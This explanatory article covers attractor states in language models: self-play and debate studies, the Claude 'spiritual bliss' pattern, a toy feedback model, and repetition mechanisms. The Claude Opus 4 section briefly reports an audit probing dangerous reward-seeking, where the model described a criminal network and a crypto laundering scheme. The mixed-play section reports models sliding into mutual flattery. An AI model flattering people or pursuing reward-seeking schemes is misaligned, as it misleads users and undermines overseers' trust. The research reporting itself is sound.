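# Attractor states in language models: how prompts and feedback can settle a model into a stable style of behaviour

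## What is an attractor state in a language model?

An attractor state in a language model is a pattern of behaviour that conversations reach from different starting points and return to after a disturbance. The pattern can be a topic, a tone, a format or a single phrase. Two copies of a chatbot talking without a task may drift into endless farewells or into repeatedly refining a plan. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, whose conversations with itself tended towards mystical talk of "spiritual bliss". The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies how something changes when the same rule is applied to it repeatedly. How well the term fits a chatbot depends on what carries over from one reply to the next.

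### How a conversation unfolds

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the choice of tokens is random, the same conversation can continue in different ways.

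A model's context is everything it reads before it writes: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. The model reads the transcript again each time the user sends a message. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay the same throughout. If a model has become effusive by the fortieth turn, it is because effusive text has built up in its context and makes an effusive continuation more likely. A new conversation normally starts without the earlier text, though some products have memory features that store notes on past conversations and insert them into the context of new ones.

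The state a model settles into depends a good deal on what stays in its context. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, its own output for 30 steps and inserted a passage of outside text partway through. Kaplanski then counted the runs in which the passage moved the loop out of its original cluster of similar texts and the loop was still outside at the end. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, this happened in about 36% of runs with a 400-token passage. When the loop kept its full history, the rate was 50% with a passage of about the same length and 75–80% with 1,500 tokens. The loops with limited context had dropped the passage within 10 to 15 steps. Outside text influences a conversation only while the context still contains that text or the replies it prompted.

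A model enters a conversation with habits learned in two stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, which enables it to continue text in almost any voice. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant, using example dialogues and rewards for replies that human or automated raters prefer. This gives the model a default character that is typically helpful, polite and quick to offer a next step. It is unclear how firmly the model keeps to that character. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that the assistant is a fictional character that post-training leaves underspecified, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from all of its training.

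### State, trajectory and basin

A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule that turns each state into the next. In a conversation, the state is the text so far, and the rule is the model together with whatever supplies the other side's messages. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run.

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, such as a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl. If you push the marble a little, it rolls back, so the bottom of the bowl is an attractor. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at a fixed point, but that point is not an attractor, because the slightest push sends the marble away for good. A limit cycle is an attractor made of several states that the system visits in a repeating order. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points from which trajectories end in it. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of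 attraction* glossary entry compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

Language models can produce both fixed points and limit cycles. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post from the MATS research programme, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 came close to a fixed point. They set out to discuss climbing and ended up sending each other the same two short lines about how gyms grade their routes. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a limit cycle. Models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds, and the wording tended to alternate between two forms. For example, a sentence about the filibuster began "In this way" in one round, "In this manner" in the next, and then "In this way" again.

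They score this alternation as one minus the average textual difference between each version and the version two rounds before it, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was weaker, scored 0.60. A sentence that never changed would also score 1, so the score alone cannot establish a cycle. Their comparison of every round with every other is better evidence, because it shows that the even-numbered versions resemble one another and so do the odd-numbered ones.

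Paraphrasing is an easy case because each new sentence replaces the old one, so the exact same state can recur. A chat transcript never returns to an earlier state because it keeps growing. When people say that a conversation has reached a fixed point or a cycle, they mean that a coarser description of it, usually of its latest replies, has stopped changing or started repeating. The common method is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and to treat a group of nearby texts as one state. Whether a conversation counts as staying in the same state therefore depends partly on where the researcher draws the borders between groups.

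Randomness raises another difficulty, because two runs of a sampled conversation can start from the same point and diverge without any outside push. In the textbook picture, each starting point belongs to one basin, which determines where the system ends up. Mathematicians faced versions of this problem long before chatbots. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, proposed a new definition to match the attractors observed in systems subject to small random disturbances. Milnor's 1985 definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have some positive chance of ending in the attractor, and that no part of the attractor be superfluous.

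A version for language models comes from Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, who studied loops in which a model keeps revising its answer to a maths problem or a game puzzle. They call a set of states A an attractor if it meets three conditions, with ε₀ and ε₁ as tolerances between 0 and 1:

- from any state in A, the chance that the next state falls outside A is below ε₀;
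- there is a larger set, the basin, and from every state in it the loop will be in A some number of steps later with probability above 1 − ε₁;
- no smaller set inside A is itself an attractor.

By this standard, an average of 53.8% of their trajectories entered an attractor within the first four states, across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark. But with the tolerance ε₀ at 0.05, a loop inside an attractor could still have about a 64% chance of leaving it within the next 20 steps. For a system that samples its replies, "attractor" has to mean a place where conversations stay for a long time relative to the conversation lengths of interest.

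### Three claims and their weaker rivals

To call a pattern in a model's conversations an attractor state is to make three claims about it:

1. Conversations reach the pattern from different starts.
2. They return to it after a disturbance, such as a change of subject or an interruption.
3. The pattern's own presence sustains it: earlier replies that show the pattern are part of what makes the next reply show it.

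The conditions that Rance and colleagues set cover both arrival from different starts and return after a disturbance, since a disturbance moves the loop to another state, from which it comes back if that state lies in the basin. They do not cover self-support. A model that gave the same answer whatever it had read would meet every condition, even though its context had no effect on the answer. The claim about self-support distinguishes this kind of default from a self-sustaining pattern. The distinction matters in practice because deleting the unwanted replies from the context should help against a self-sustaining pattern but will not affect a default.

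Several weaker explanations can account for a transcript that looks just like an attractor, such as one in which a chatbot has been answering in rhyming verse for thirty turns.

If a system prompt contains an instruction to write in verse, the resulting verse is a one-off prompting effect, a change of behaviour that lasts only while the text that caused it is present and influential. The model keeps writing verse because the instruction is still in the context, and it would do so just as well without the earlier poems.

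The model may instead have rhymed once for some passing reason, which made another rhyme more likely. All chat models show some of this effect, called carryover, because they read their own replies. But carryover can fade, with each poem slightly less likely than the one before, until the conversation is back in prose. A reader who stops at the third poem cannot tell whether the run is about to end.

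The model may also be writing in verse only because the user is. In that case, it would stop rhyming if the user wrote plainly. This explanation is harder to apply when the other speaker is another model, or a person whose mood follows the model's, because the model's style then partly shapes the messages that elicit it. The two speakers may together sustain a style that neither would sustain alone, so it is best to say whether a claim is about the model or the conversation.

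### A toy example of feedback

A little arithmetic shows how fading carryover differs from a pattern that holds itself in place. The numbers are an illustration only and are not a fit to any model. Let p be the chance that a reply shows some style, and suppose that this chance alone determines the chance for the following reply:

next p = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 8p))

The more likely the style was last time, the more likely it is next time. Now weaken the feedback:

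next p = 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2p))

| Feedback | Start | Next five replies | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.55 | 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.18, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.69, 0.59, 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.31, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.50 |

Under strong feedback, there are two attractors, at about 0.98 and 0.02, and the boundary between their basins is at 0.5. Two conversations that start almost alike but on opposite sides of that boundary end at opposite extremes. Under weak feedback, even conversations that start far apart end in the same place, and the difference between them has almost disappeared after five replies.

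This happens because the strong rule roughly doubles a small gap from the midpoint, p = 0.5, with each reply, while the weak rule roughly halves it. Under the strong rule, a slight lean therefore grows until it levels off. Both rules have the form 1/(1 + exp(k/2 − kp)), where k is the strength of the feedback (8 in the strong case, 2 in the weak one). Each reply multiplies a small gap by about k/4, so the starting point has a lasting effect only when k is above 4. Below that, it affects only the first few turns, which is fading carryover.

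The strong rule also shows that a pattern can be an attractor even if a large enough disturbance dislodges it. A conversation that has settled at 0.98 and is pushed down to 0.70 recovers through 0.83 and 0.93 to 0.98. A push down to 0.40 moves it into the other basin, and it then falls through 0.31 and 0.18 towards 0.02.

Under weak feedback, 0.5 is also an attractor in the mathematical sense, and every possible starting point is in its basin. If the style disappears completely, so that p is 0, the next reply still has a 27% chance of showing it, and the chance climbs from there to 0.5. The model would settle at 0.5 whatever had come before. Under strong feedback, the chance after the style disappears is about 2%, and the style stays gone. Only strong feedback produces a high level of the style that depends on the style already being there.

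In a popular explanation of the Claude case, Scott Alexander suggested that a bias too small to notice in any single answer builds up over hundreds of exchanges when output keeps becoming input (*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He added that this was "just a theory". In the toy model, feedback alone is not enough, because a small bias builds up only if each turn amplifies the bias in its input. Otherwise the bias settles at a modest level and stays there however long the conversation runs.

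Real conversations are more complicated than this toy model. A language model reads many earlier replies, not just the last one, and has more than one style available. It also samples actual replies, while the toy only updates a probability, so a run of unlikely replies can move a real conversation across the threshold between styles without any outside influence.

### How loosely researchers use the word

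Few people who write about attractor states establish all three claims first, and they often use the term to mean only "where conversations tend to end up". The *models have some pretty funny attractor states* post ran each model against itself for 30 turns from five opening prompts and recorded patterns that were roughly consistent across them. All five prompts were open invitations like "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", so their agreement is weak evidence about what happens when conversations start very differently. The climbing conversation is better evidence, though it covers only one topic. In the comments, a reader doubted that one listed behaviour, in which Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been a human all along, was an attractor, and the author replied that it had appeared only once.

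Ko and Geiping are more careful, describing "attractor-like basins" and saying that they mean this as an analogy. In their 20-turn debates between two copies of the same model, the conversations began in a shared region of embedding space and separated into a different region for each model. Repeated runs of selected models ended in comparable regions. This is good evidence that the endpoints are model-specific, but it doesn't show whether the earlier replies keep the conversation there or the model's defaults would have led to the same place anyway. They also use "basin" for the region where conversations end, whereas in dynamical systems it means the set of starting points that lead to an attractor.

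Other definitions don't involve starting points, so a single run can be enough to identify an attractor. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) defines a cluster as a stretch of one run in which successive texts stay similar, and the attractor as the average of their embeddings. Tacheny explicitly redefines the term, arguing that the classical stability theorems rest on conditions that nobody can verify for a language model. Kaplanski likewise presents clusters as measurements of where texts land, not as proof of attractors inside the model.

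The definition of an attractor and what was measured differ most in *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026), which describes attractors as "stable patterns that resist perturbation up to a point". Bricknell gave the model DeepSeek V3 a thousand long conversations, asked it after each one which part of it felt "most alive right now", and found that the answers fell into five clusters. No conversation continued past that question, so the experiment could not test whether any pattern resisted perturbation. A commenter suggested asking a very different question to see whether the same five clusters would still appear.

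## What do models settle into when they talk to each other?

The simplest way to look for attractor states is to let a model talk to a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. No person adds anything after the opening message.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic documented the bliss pattern while testing Claude Opus 4 before its release. The company's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on such tests, includes an assessment of Claude Opus 4's possible welfare. For that assessment, Anthropic staff connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They then analysed the wording of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long.

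In 90–100% of the interactions, the two copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. Later they thanked and praised each other profusely, in language that grew more spiritual and poetic. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and many contained Sanskrit, messages made of emoji, or blank space in place of words. The copies rarely mentioned supernatural beings, and their themes were closer to Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. In one sample transcript, a copy opens by suggesting that the two compare their experiences as AI models. Near the end, they exchange "Namaste", folded-hands emoji and stage directions for silence.

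The transcripts shared much of their vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, on average 96 times, or about three times per turn. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and each appeared in at least 99% of transcripts. Anthropic gives no comparison with ordinary conversations. Some of the other top words, such as "every" and "feel", are common in any conversation, but ordinary usage is unlikely to explain the counts for "dance" and "eternal".

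Emoji use varied much more between conversations. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but it appeared in only 16.5% of transcripts, and one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total. The shared vocabulary is therefore better evidence than the emoji that the conversations settle into a similar state.

All of these conversations began with much the same invitation. Anthropic's automated audits are more informative because they gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of the interactions still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one audit, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behaviour, and early on the model described a criminal network with darknet nodes and a scheme for laundering cryptocurrency. By the end, it was writing single characters for "one" and "emptiness" and invoking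 Tathagata, a title of the Buddha.

This is the strongest evidence that conversations with very different starts tend toward this state. The evidence is limited because about 87% of the audits had not reached the state by turn 50. Either most of those starts lie outside the basin, or 50 turns is too short to get there. Anthropic added that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way and had seen no comparable state.

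*Claude Finds God* is a July 2025 interview in the magazine *Asterisk* with Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and Kyle Fish, who works there on model welfare. Bowman called the bliss state the default outcome, especially for Opus. He said that a prompt can steer a conversation elsewhere, but if the models simply discuss some topic, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move into the bliss state.

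Bowman had also tried to produce a different ending. Hobbyists had posted conversations between Claude models full of apocalyptic prophecy, and he wrote opening prompts in the same vein. He got almost none of that behaviour, while the bliss state kept appearing across his experiments. His report is informal and gives no counts, but it is consistent with the bliss state having a wide basin.

These conversations may not end in bliss. Fish described how a coherent discussion of consciousness becomes more speculative, then manic and blissful, and finally calm and almost empty. Bowman had seen many turns of nothing followed by a single candle emoji. One of the interviewers, Clara Collier, pointed out that a self-reinforcing pattern ought to become more and more manic instead of calming down. Fish agreed that a simple extrapolation would predict a different path at several points. If long conversations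 stay in the quiet phase once they reach it, the attractor is the silence, and the ecstatic phase that gave the state its name is a stage on the way there. Conversations of 30 turns are too short to show whether they do.

The late phases also depend on the models having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual talk, emoji or silence of the bliss state. Fish thought this could have several explanations, one being that the models go further only because the set-up obliges them to keep replying.

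### Later Claude models

Later Claude models settle into different patterns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of results from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Each conversation opened with a variant of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows the summary's figures for the most common topic and the endings it highlights. A dash means the summary gives no figure.

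| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, about 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, about 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity, about 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, about 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

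The 35% for Claude Opus 4 need not conflict with the 90–100% from a year earlier. The earlier figure includes every conversation that turned to consciousness, self-awareness or existence at all, while the later one seems to be based on a single main topic for each conversation. The summary also defines the bliss ending by affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which is narrower than what Anthropic described in 2025. The 32% for Claude Opus 4.1 therefore does not show a decline from "most" of the conversations with Claude Opus 4.

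The more recent change is harder to explain by definitions. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the bliss ending disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. Mystical bliss therefore depended on something about particular models, and isn't inevitable for Claude models, let alone for language models in general.

In the emoji ending that replaced it, the messages shrink until the two copies send each other single symbols. Claude Mythos Preview more often stays coherent but repeats itself. In a typical conversation, one copy begins by raising its uncertainty about its own experience and asking for an unrehearsed reflection. The two often write something together, such as a sonnet about recursion. Then they try to finish, exchange thanks and emoji, and end up discussing the pressure to end the conversation and how impossible it is to end it.

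That complaint is accurate, because the software runs each conversation for 30 turns whether or not the models have anything left to say. Plausibly, all of these endings arise because two polite assistants have finished their conversation but each still has to answer the other's goodbye. Claude Opus 4 filled the remaining turns with mysticism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with emoji, and Claude Mythos Preview with remarks about having to continue. If this explanation is right, giving the models the option to leave would prevent most of the endings in the table, as it largely did for Claude Opus 4's bliss state.

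### Different developers, different endings

The MATS programme's February 2026 survey, which produced the climbing conversation, compared models from many developers. All were supposed to have the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant".

GPT-5.2 turned open-ended chat into procedures. In one conversation, two copies drafted a "Growth Contract" for career development. By version 3.1, each was asking the other for details of its job. One replied that it had no job, so the other chose "engineering" and proposed projects that were not meant for any particular person. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, escalated into techno-mystical language that mixed physics vocabulary with talk of gods and infinite echoes, much of it in capital letters.

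Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies questioned each other's honesty about their own experience, then agreed that the conversation had come to a natural end and said goodbye. They then sent a few blank messages, until one copy remarked that exchanging silence was just the final form of the loop. Some models had no signature pattern, such as the open OLMo models, which drifted through varied topics and some repetitive farewells.

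A model's manner of talking may stay more constant between conversations than its topic, so sorting conversations by subject alone can miss a resemblance. In one variation from the survey, one copy of Grok played a human user. The conversation began with advice on spreadsheets and never turned mystical, but it still escalated, and by the later turns the two copies were shouting in capitals about fantasy football and video-game bosses. Similarly, GPT-5.2 discussed climbing as a chain of technical faults to diagnose, even under a system prompt that forbade its usual pattern.

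In the published transcripts, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat the exchange as one between two AIs from the start, although nothing in the system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", would tell them so. A reader suspected that these runs had used a different prompt, one that was in the survey's code but switched off. The author's reply did not address this, but it quoted a message in which the model mentioned a set-up describing "a conversation between two AI instances". That fits the reader's suspicion, though a model can also make up such a detail. If the prompt did include that description, the talk of AI experience is at least partly a one-off prompting effect.

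The same reader had a mundane explanation for the one conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been human all along. The message began with a label that, as far as the reader knew, marks the user's turn in Anthropic's chat format, so the model had probably slipped into writing the user's side of the transcript. The other copy replied with another question, and the conversation ended only because it reached its limit of 30 turns. When the author later asked the model whether it was a human or Claude, it answered that it was Claude.

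### Debates between copies of one model

Open-ended chat doesn't show whether these patterns persist when models have a specific subject to discuss. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on each of 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. The system prompt placed both speakers in an online discussion forum and gave one a supporting viewpoint and the other an opposing one. Every debate on a topic opened with the same neutral message. Each of the eight models debated a copy of itself, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so for only 10 turns because of the cost.

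The models soon stopped debating and started agreeing with each other. Ko and Geiping had another language model score each message, rating agreement from −1 to 1. Across all their conversations, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Rebuttals fell from about 16% of the argumentative content to 6%.

Beyond this general friendliness, each model ended its conversations differently. In a debate on medical marijuana, two copies of GPT-4o mini finished by calling each other's commitment commendable. GPT-4.1 nano ended up repeating the same advice about phones in schools in nearly identical words. Nvidia's Nemotron repeated slogans, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept interrupting the debate to comment on how it was going. Claude Opus 4.5 ended one debate in fragments such as "Stillness shared" and "Here", similar to the quiet phase that Bowman and Fish described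 for an earlier Opus model.

Some models' debates ended much more repetitively than others. Ko and Geiping measured the overlap in wording between consecutive turns, where 1 would mean identical text. The overlap levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but reached only about 0.2 for Claude and Grok. The GPT, Gemini and Nemotron debates came fairly close to a fixed point, at least in wording, while the Claude and Grok debates settled into a recognisable style at most.

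### How separate are the endpoints?

To compare whole conversations, Ko and Geiping converted every reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. Replies about zoos naturally lie near other replies about zoos, whichever model wrote them. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted from each embedding the average embedding of all replies on the same topic. What remains reflects how a reply differs from the others on its subject. They then took the final reply of each debate as its endpoint and calculated a basin separation score for each model A:

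separation score of A = D(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, where B is the other model for which this distance is smallest. The scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping stress that all eight models score above 1, which they interpret as a sign that the nearest other model is farther away than the model's own spread.

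But no model could have failed. The average squared distance from A's endpoints to any fixed point equals W(A) plus the squared distance from A's centre to that point, so D(A, B) always equals W(A) plus the average squared distance from B's endpoints to A's centre. Dividing by W(A) therefore gives a score of at least 1. Even if B's endpoints were identical to A's, the score would be 2.

A threshold of 2 is therefore more useful. Below 2, the rival's endpoints are, on average, closer to A's centre than A's own endpoints are. The table shows the separation scores alongside another measure from Ko and Geiping, the spread of a model's replies across topics at the final turn divided by the spread at turn 1.

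| Model | Separation score | Final spread ÷ first spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Four of the eight models score below 2. For each of them, the nearest other model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose endpoints form a compact group close to the middle of the other models' much wider groups. An attractor that draws conversations in from different starts should also make their endpoints more alike, but the spread column shows this for only three models. For the other five, the debates on different topics grew further apart.

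The model still has a detectable but small effect on where a debate ends. Ko and Geiping calculated silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. When they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, they almost never got a score like the one for the real labels. The published plots make the models look far more separate because they show only the two directions in which the self-play replies vary most.

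Well-separated endpoints might reflect only writing style. If Grok always writes one way and Claude another, their replies will differ from first to last. Ko and Geiping found that the models start in a shared region, which partly answers this objection, because a fixed style would separate the models at the first reply and then leave the gap unchanged. But the shared start is weak evidence by itself. Six of the eight models have the same spread at turn 1 to four decimal places, which suggests that the first point is the common opening message rather than a reply. The gradual separation afterwards is stronger evidence, and it suggests that something accumulates as the debate goes on.

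Three checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of the design. Ko and Geiping repeated the runs with three random seeds. They also replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral discussants, and the models' paths still separated. The results were broadly the same with a different embedding model.

These results don't show whether the patterns are stable, because nobody interrupted a debate that seemed to have settled, or changed its subject, to see whether the old pattern came back. The debates may not even have settled, since they were still drifting away from their original topics at turn 20.

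### When two different models meet

Mixed-play, a conversation between two different models, shows how much a model's usual ending depends on the other model. In one example from the MATS survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a ritual for it. Claude then pointed out that they seemed to have locked into a pattern, and Grok agreed, but they still ended by sending each other the same few symbols.

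Ko and Geiping measured this kind of influence across 16 pairs of models, one of which they list twice. Suppose that on some topic model A ends at point a when it debates itself, model B ends at point b when it debates itself, and A ends at point m when it debates B. They define the partnerward pull on A as:

pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which picks out the part of A's movement that lies in B's direction. A pull of 0 means A has moved no closer to B's usual ending along the line between them, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the full distance along it. For example, if a is (0, 0), b is (4, 0) and m is (1, 3), the pull is 4/16, or 0.25. A has covered a quarter of the distance towards B, and its three units of sideways movement do not count.

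Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists its partners and that GPT-4.1 nano is especially malleable. Haiku debated five different partners, but GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so its high figure may be due as much to that pairing as to the model itself.

A pull above zero can also appear when the partner has no influence. Because replies are partly random, any one self-play endpoint lies some way from the model's typical endpoint on that topic, which also puts it slightly farther, on average, from every other model's endpoint. A fresh run would tend to land nearer the typical endpoint, and the formula would count that as pull. Ko and Geiping report no baseline for this effect. They did estimate one for the sideways movement, and it explains most of that movement, which averaged 0.82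 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, compared with 0.75 expected from the ordinary spread across topics.

Their other measure, contraction, is less exposed to this problem. It compares the distance between the two models' endpoints when they debate each other with the distance between their self-play endpoints:

contraction = 1 − (distance in mixed-play / distance in self-play)

On average, two models that debated each other closed 23.6% of the gap between them in self-play, so most of the difference remained. The pairs varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0% of the gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up slightly farther apart than in self-play.

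The models' influence on each other shows most clearly in what they wrote. Ko and Geiping compared how strongly each model showed a trait with a given partner and in self-play. Claude Haiku already commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and debating it raised its partners' scores for such commentary by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised its partners' flattery scores by 0.12, Qwen 3.5 by 0.10 and GPT-4o mini by 0.08.

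In a debate about banning phones, Claude Haiku asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether they had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised the question at length, and soon both models were in a new loop, discussing their own discussion. When the same Gemini model debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two traded compliments until they were hardly arguing.

These transfers show that the endings depend at least partly on the context, since a pure default would not change with the partner. But the partner was present for all 20 turns, which is like leaning on the marble in the bowl for the whole experiment instead of pushing it once. We therefore can't tell from these debates whether Gemini would have gone back to its own pattern if Haiku had left.

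The models' opinions changed differently from their style. Ko and Geiping had each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. Without assigned sides, each model levelled off at its own position rather than growing ever more extreme, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku somewhat below the midpoint. When different models debated from assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had started on, and some GPT opposers ended up supporting the proposal. Grok's debates became more alike in the embeddings, but its positions hardly moved and the two sides still disagreed.

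## Why does a model's own output reinforce itself?

A language model can continue the words "I love" in many ways. If the context already contains "I love oranges", the model is much more likely to write "oranges" after the next "I love", because it has an example to copy. This tendency to copy is the simplest way a model's output makes similar output more likely.

### Repeated sentences

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence 100 times in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each word in each repetition. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

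One earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, even in the random strings. Further repetitions raised the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and reached high levels after only a few repetitions. A model's own sentences tend to start out probable, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A model is therefore more likely to get stuck repeating something it wrote than an odd sentence from someone else.

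The model's tendency to repeat itself plausibly comes from learning that copying is useful in general. Names and set phrases recur throughout a document, so a word that followed "South" once will often follow it again. The tendency can't come from seeing many repeated sentences, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text directly repeat the one before.

Researchers have traced part of this copying to induction heads, components of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever came next. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some neurons in the middle layers detect repeating patterns, while others near the output make the model more likely to reproduce them. Many of these neurons amplify signals from induction heads.

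The mechanism that copies earlier text also gives a model the useful ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that manipulating induction heads reduced repetition but also weakened this ability.

A loop can also start for one reason and continue for another. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave small open models called Pythia the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. They then put each repeated phrase twice into a fresh prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by imitation.

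The two kinds of loop had identical wording, but the model produced them differently. In the spontaneous loops, its confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the imitated loops, its confidence started low and rose, and it relied on a partly different set of heads. Two heads were active in both, but in the spontaneous loops they peaked only at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that by then the loop itself provided the examples that triggered the copying.

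### When repetition is more than copying

Exact loops have become rarer in ordinary chat models but are common in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several reasoning models on competition mathematics. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as rarely as the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

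Pipis and colleagues also tested whether a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, a question that applies to real reasoning models too, in small models trained to walk through a graph from a start point to a goal. With the normal training data, the chance of going back to the start stayed roughly constant no matter how often the model had already done so. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the chance rose towards certainty as a loop went on. In this task, the model's confidence grew only if its training data included loops that tended to continue. The researchers suggest that real models may learn this pattern from the few heavily repetitive texts in their pre-training data.

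In another version of the task, part of what looked like self-reinforcement came from a persistent bias in the model's predictions, not from the model reading its own choices. At one junction, the model should have chosen evenly among five branches. Its top-ranked option was the same on about 80% of consecutive visits and its second-ranked option on about 60%, compared with around 20% expected by chance. The model copying its last choice could explain the first figure but not the second, because greedy decoding never selects the second-ranked option. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens broke most of these loops.

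*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than either experiment to explaining how a model gets stuck on an idea while its wording keeps changing. It introduces a set of 700 arithmetic problems and puzzles that tend to cause loops. In one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 56% of attempts at these problems ended in a loop, compared with about 7% on a general set of hard questions.

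The researchers sorted this model's sentences into 200 groups according to its internal activations, then tracked the order in which the groups appeared. The model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words before it began repeating sentences word for word. These loops often followed an impasse, with a burst of sentences beginning "But" or "Wait". Once the exact repetition started, the model gave almost all the probability to a single next token at each step. Its attention went mostly to the start of the text and to the latest tokens, so when the latest tokens were repetitive, little else influenced what came next.

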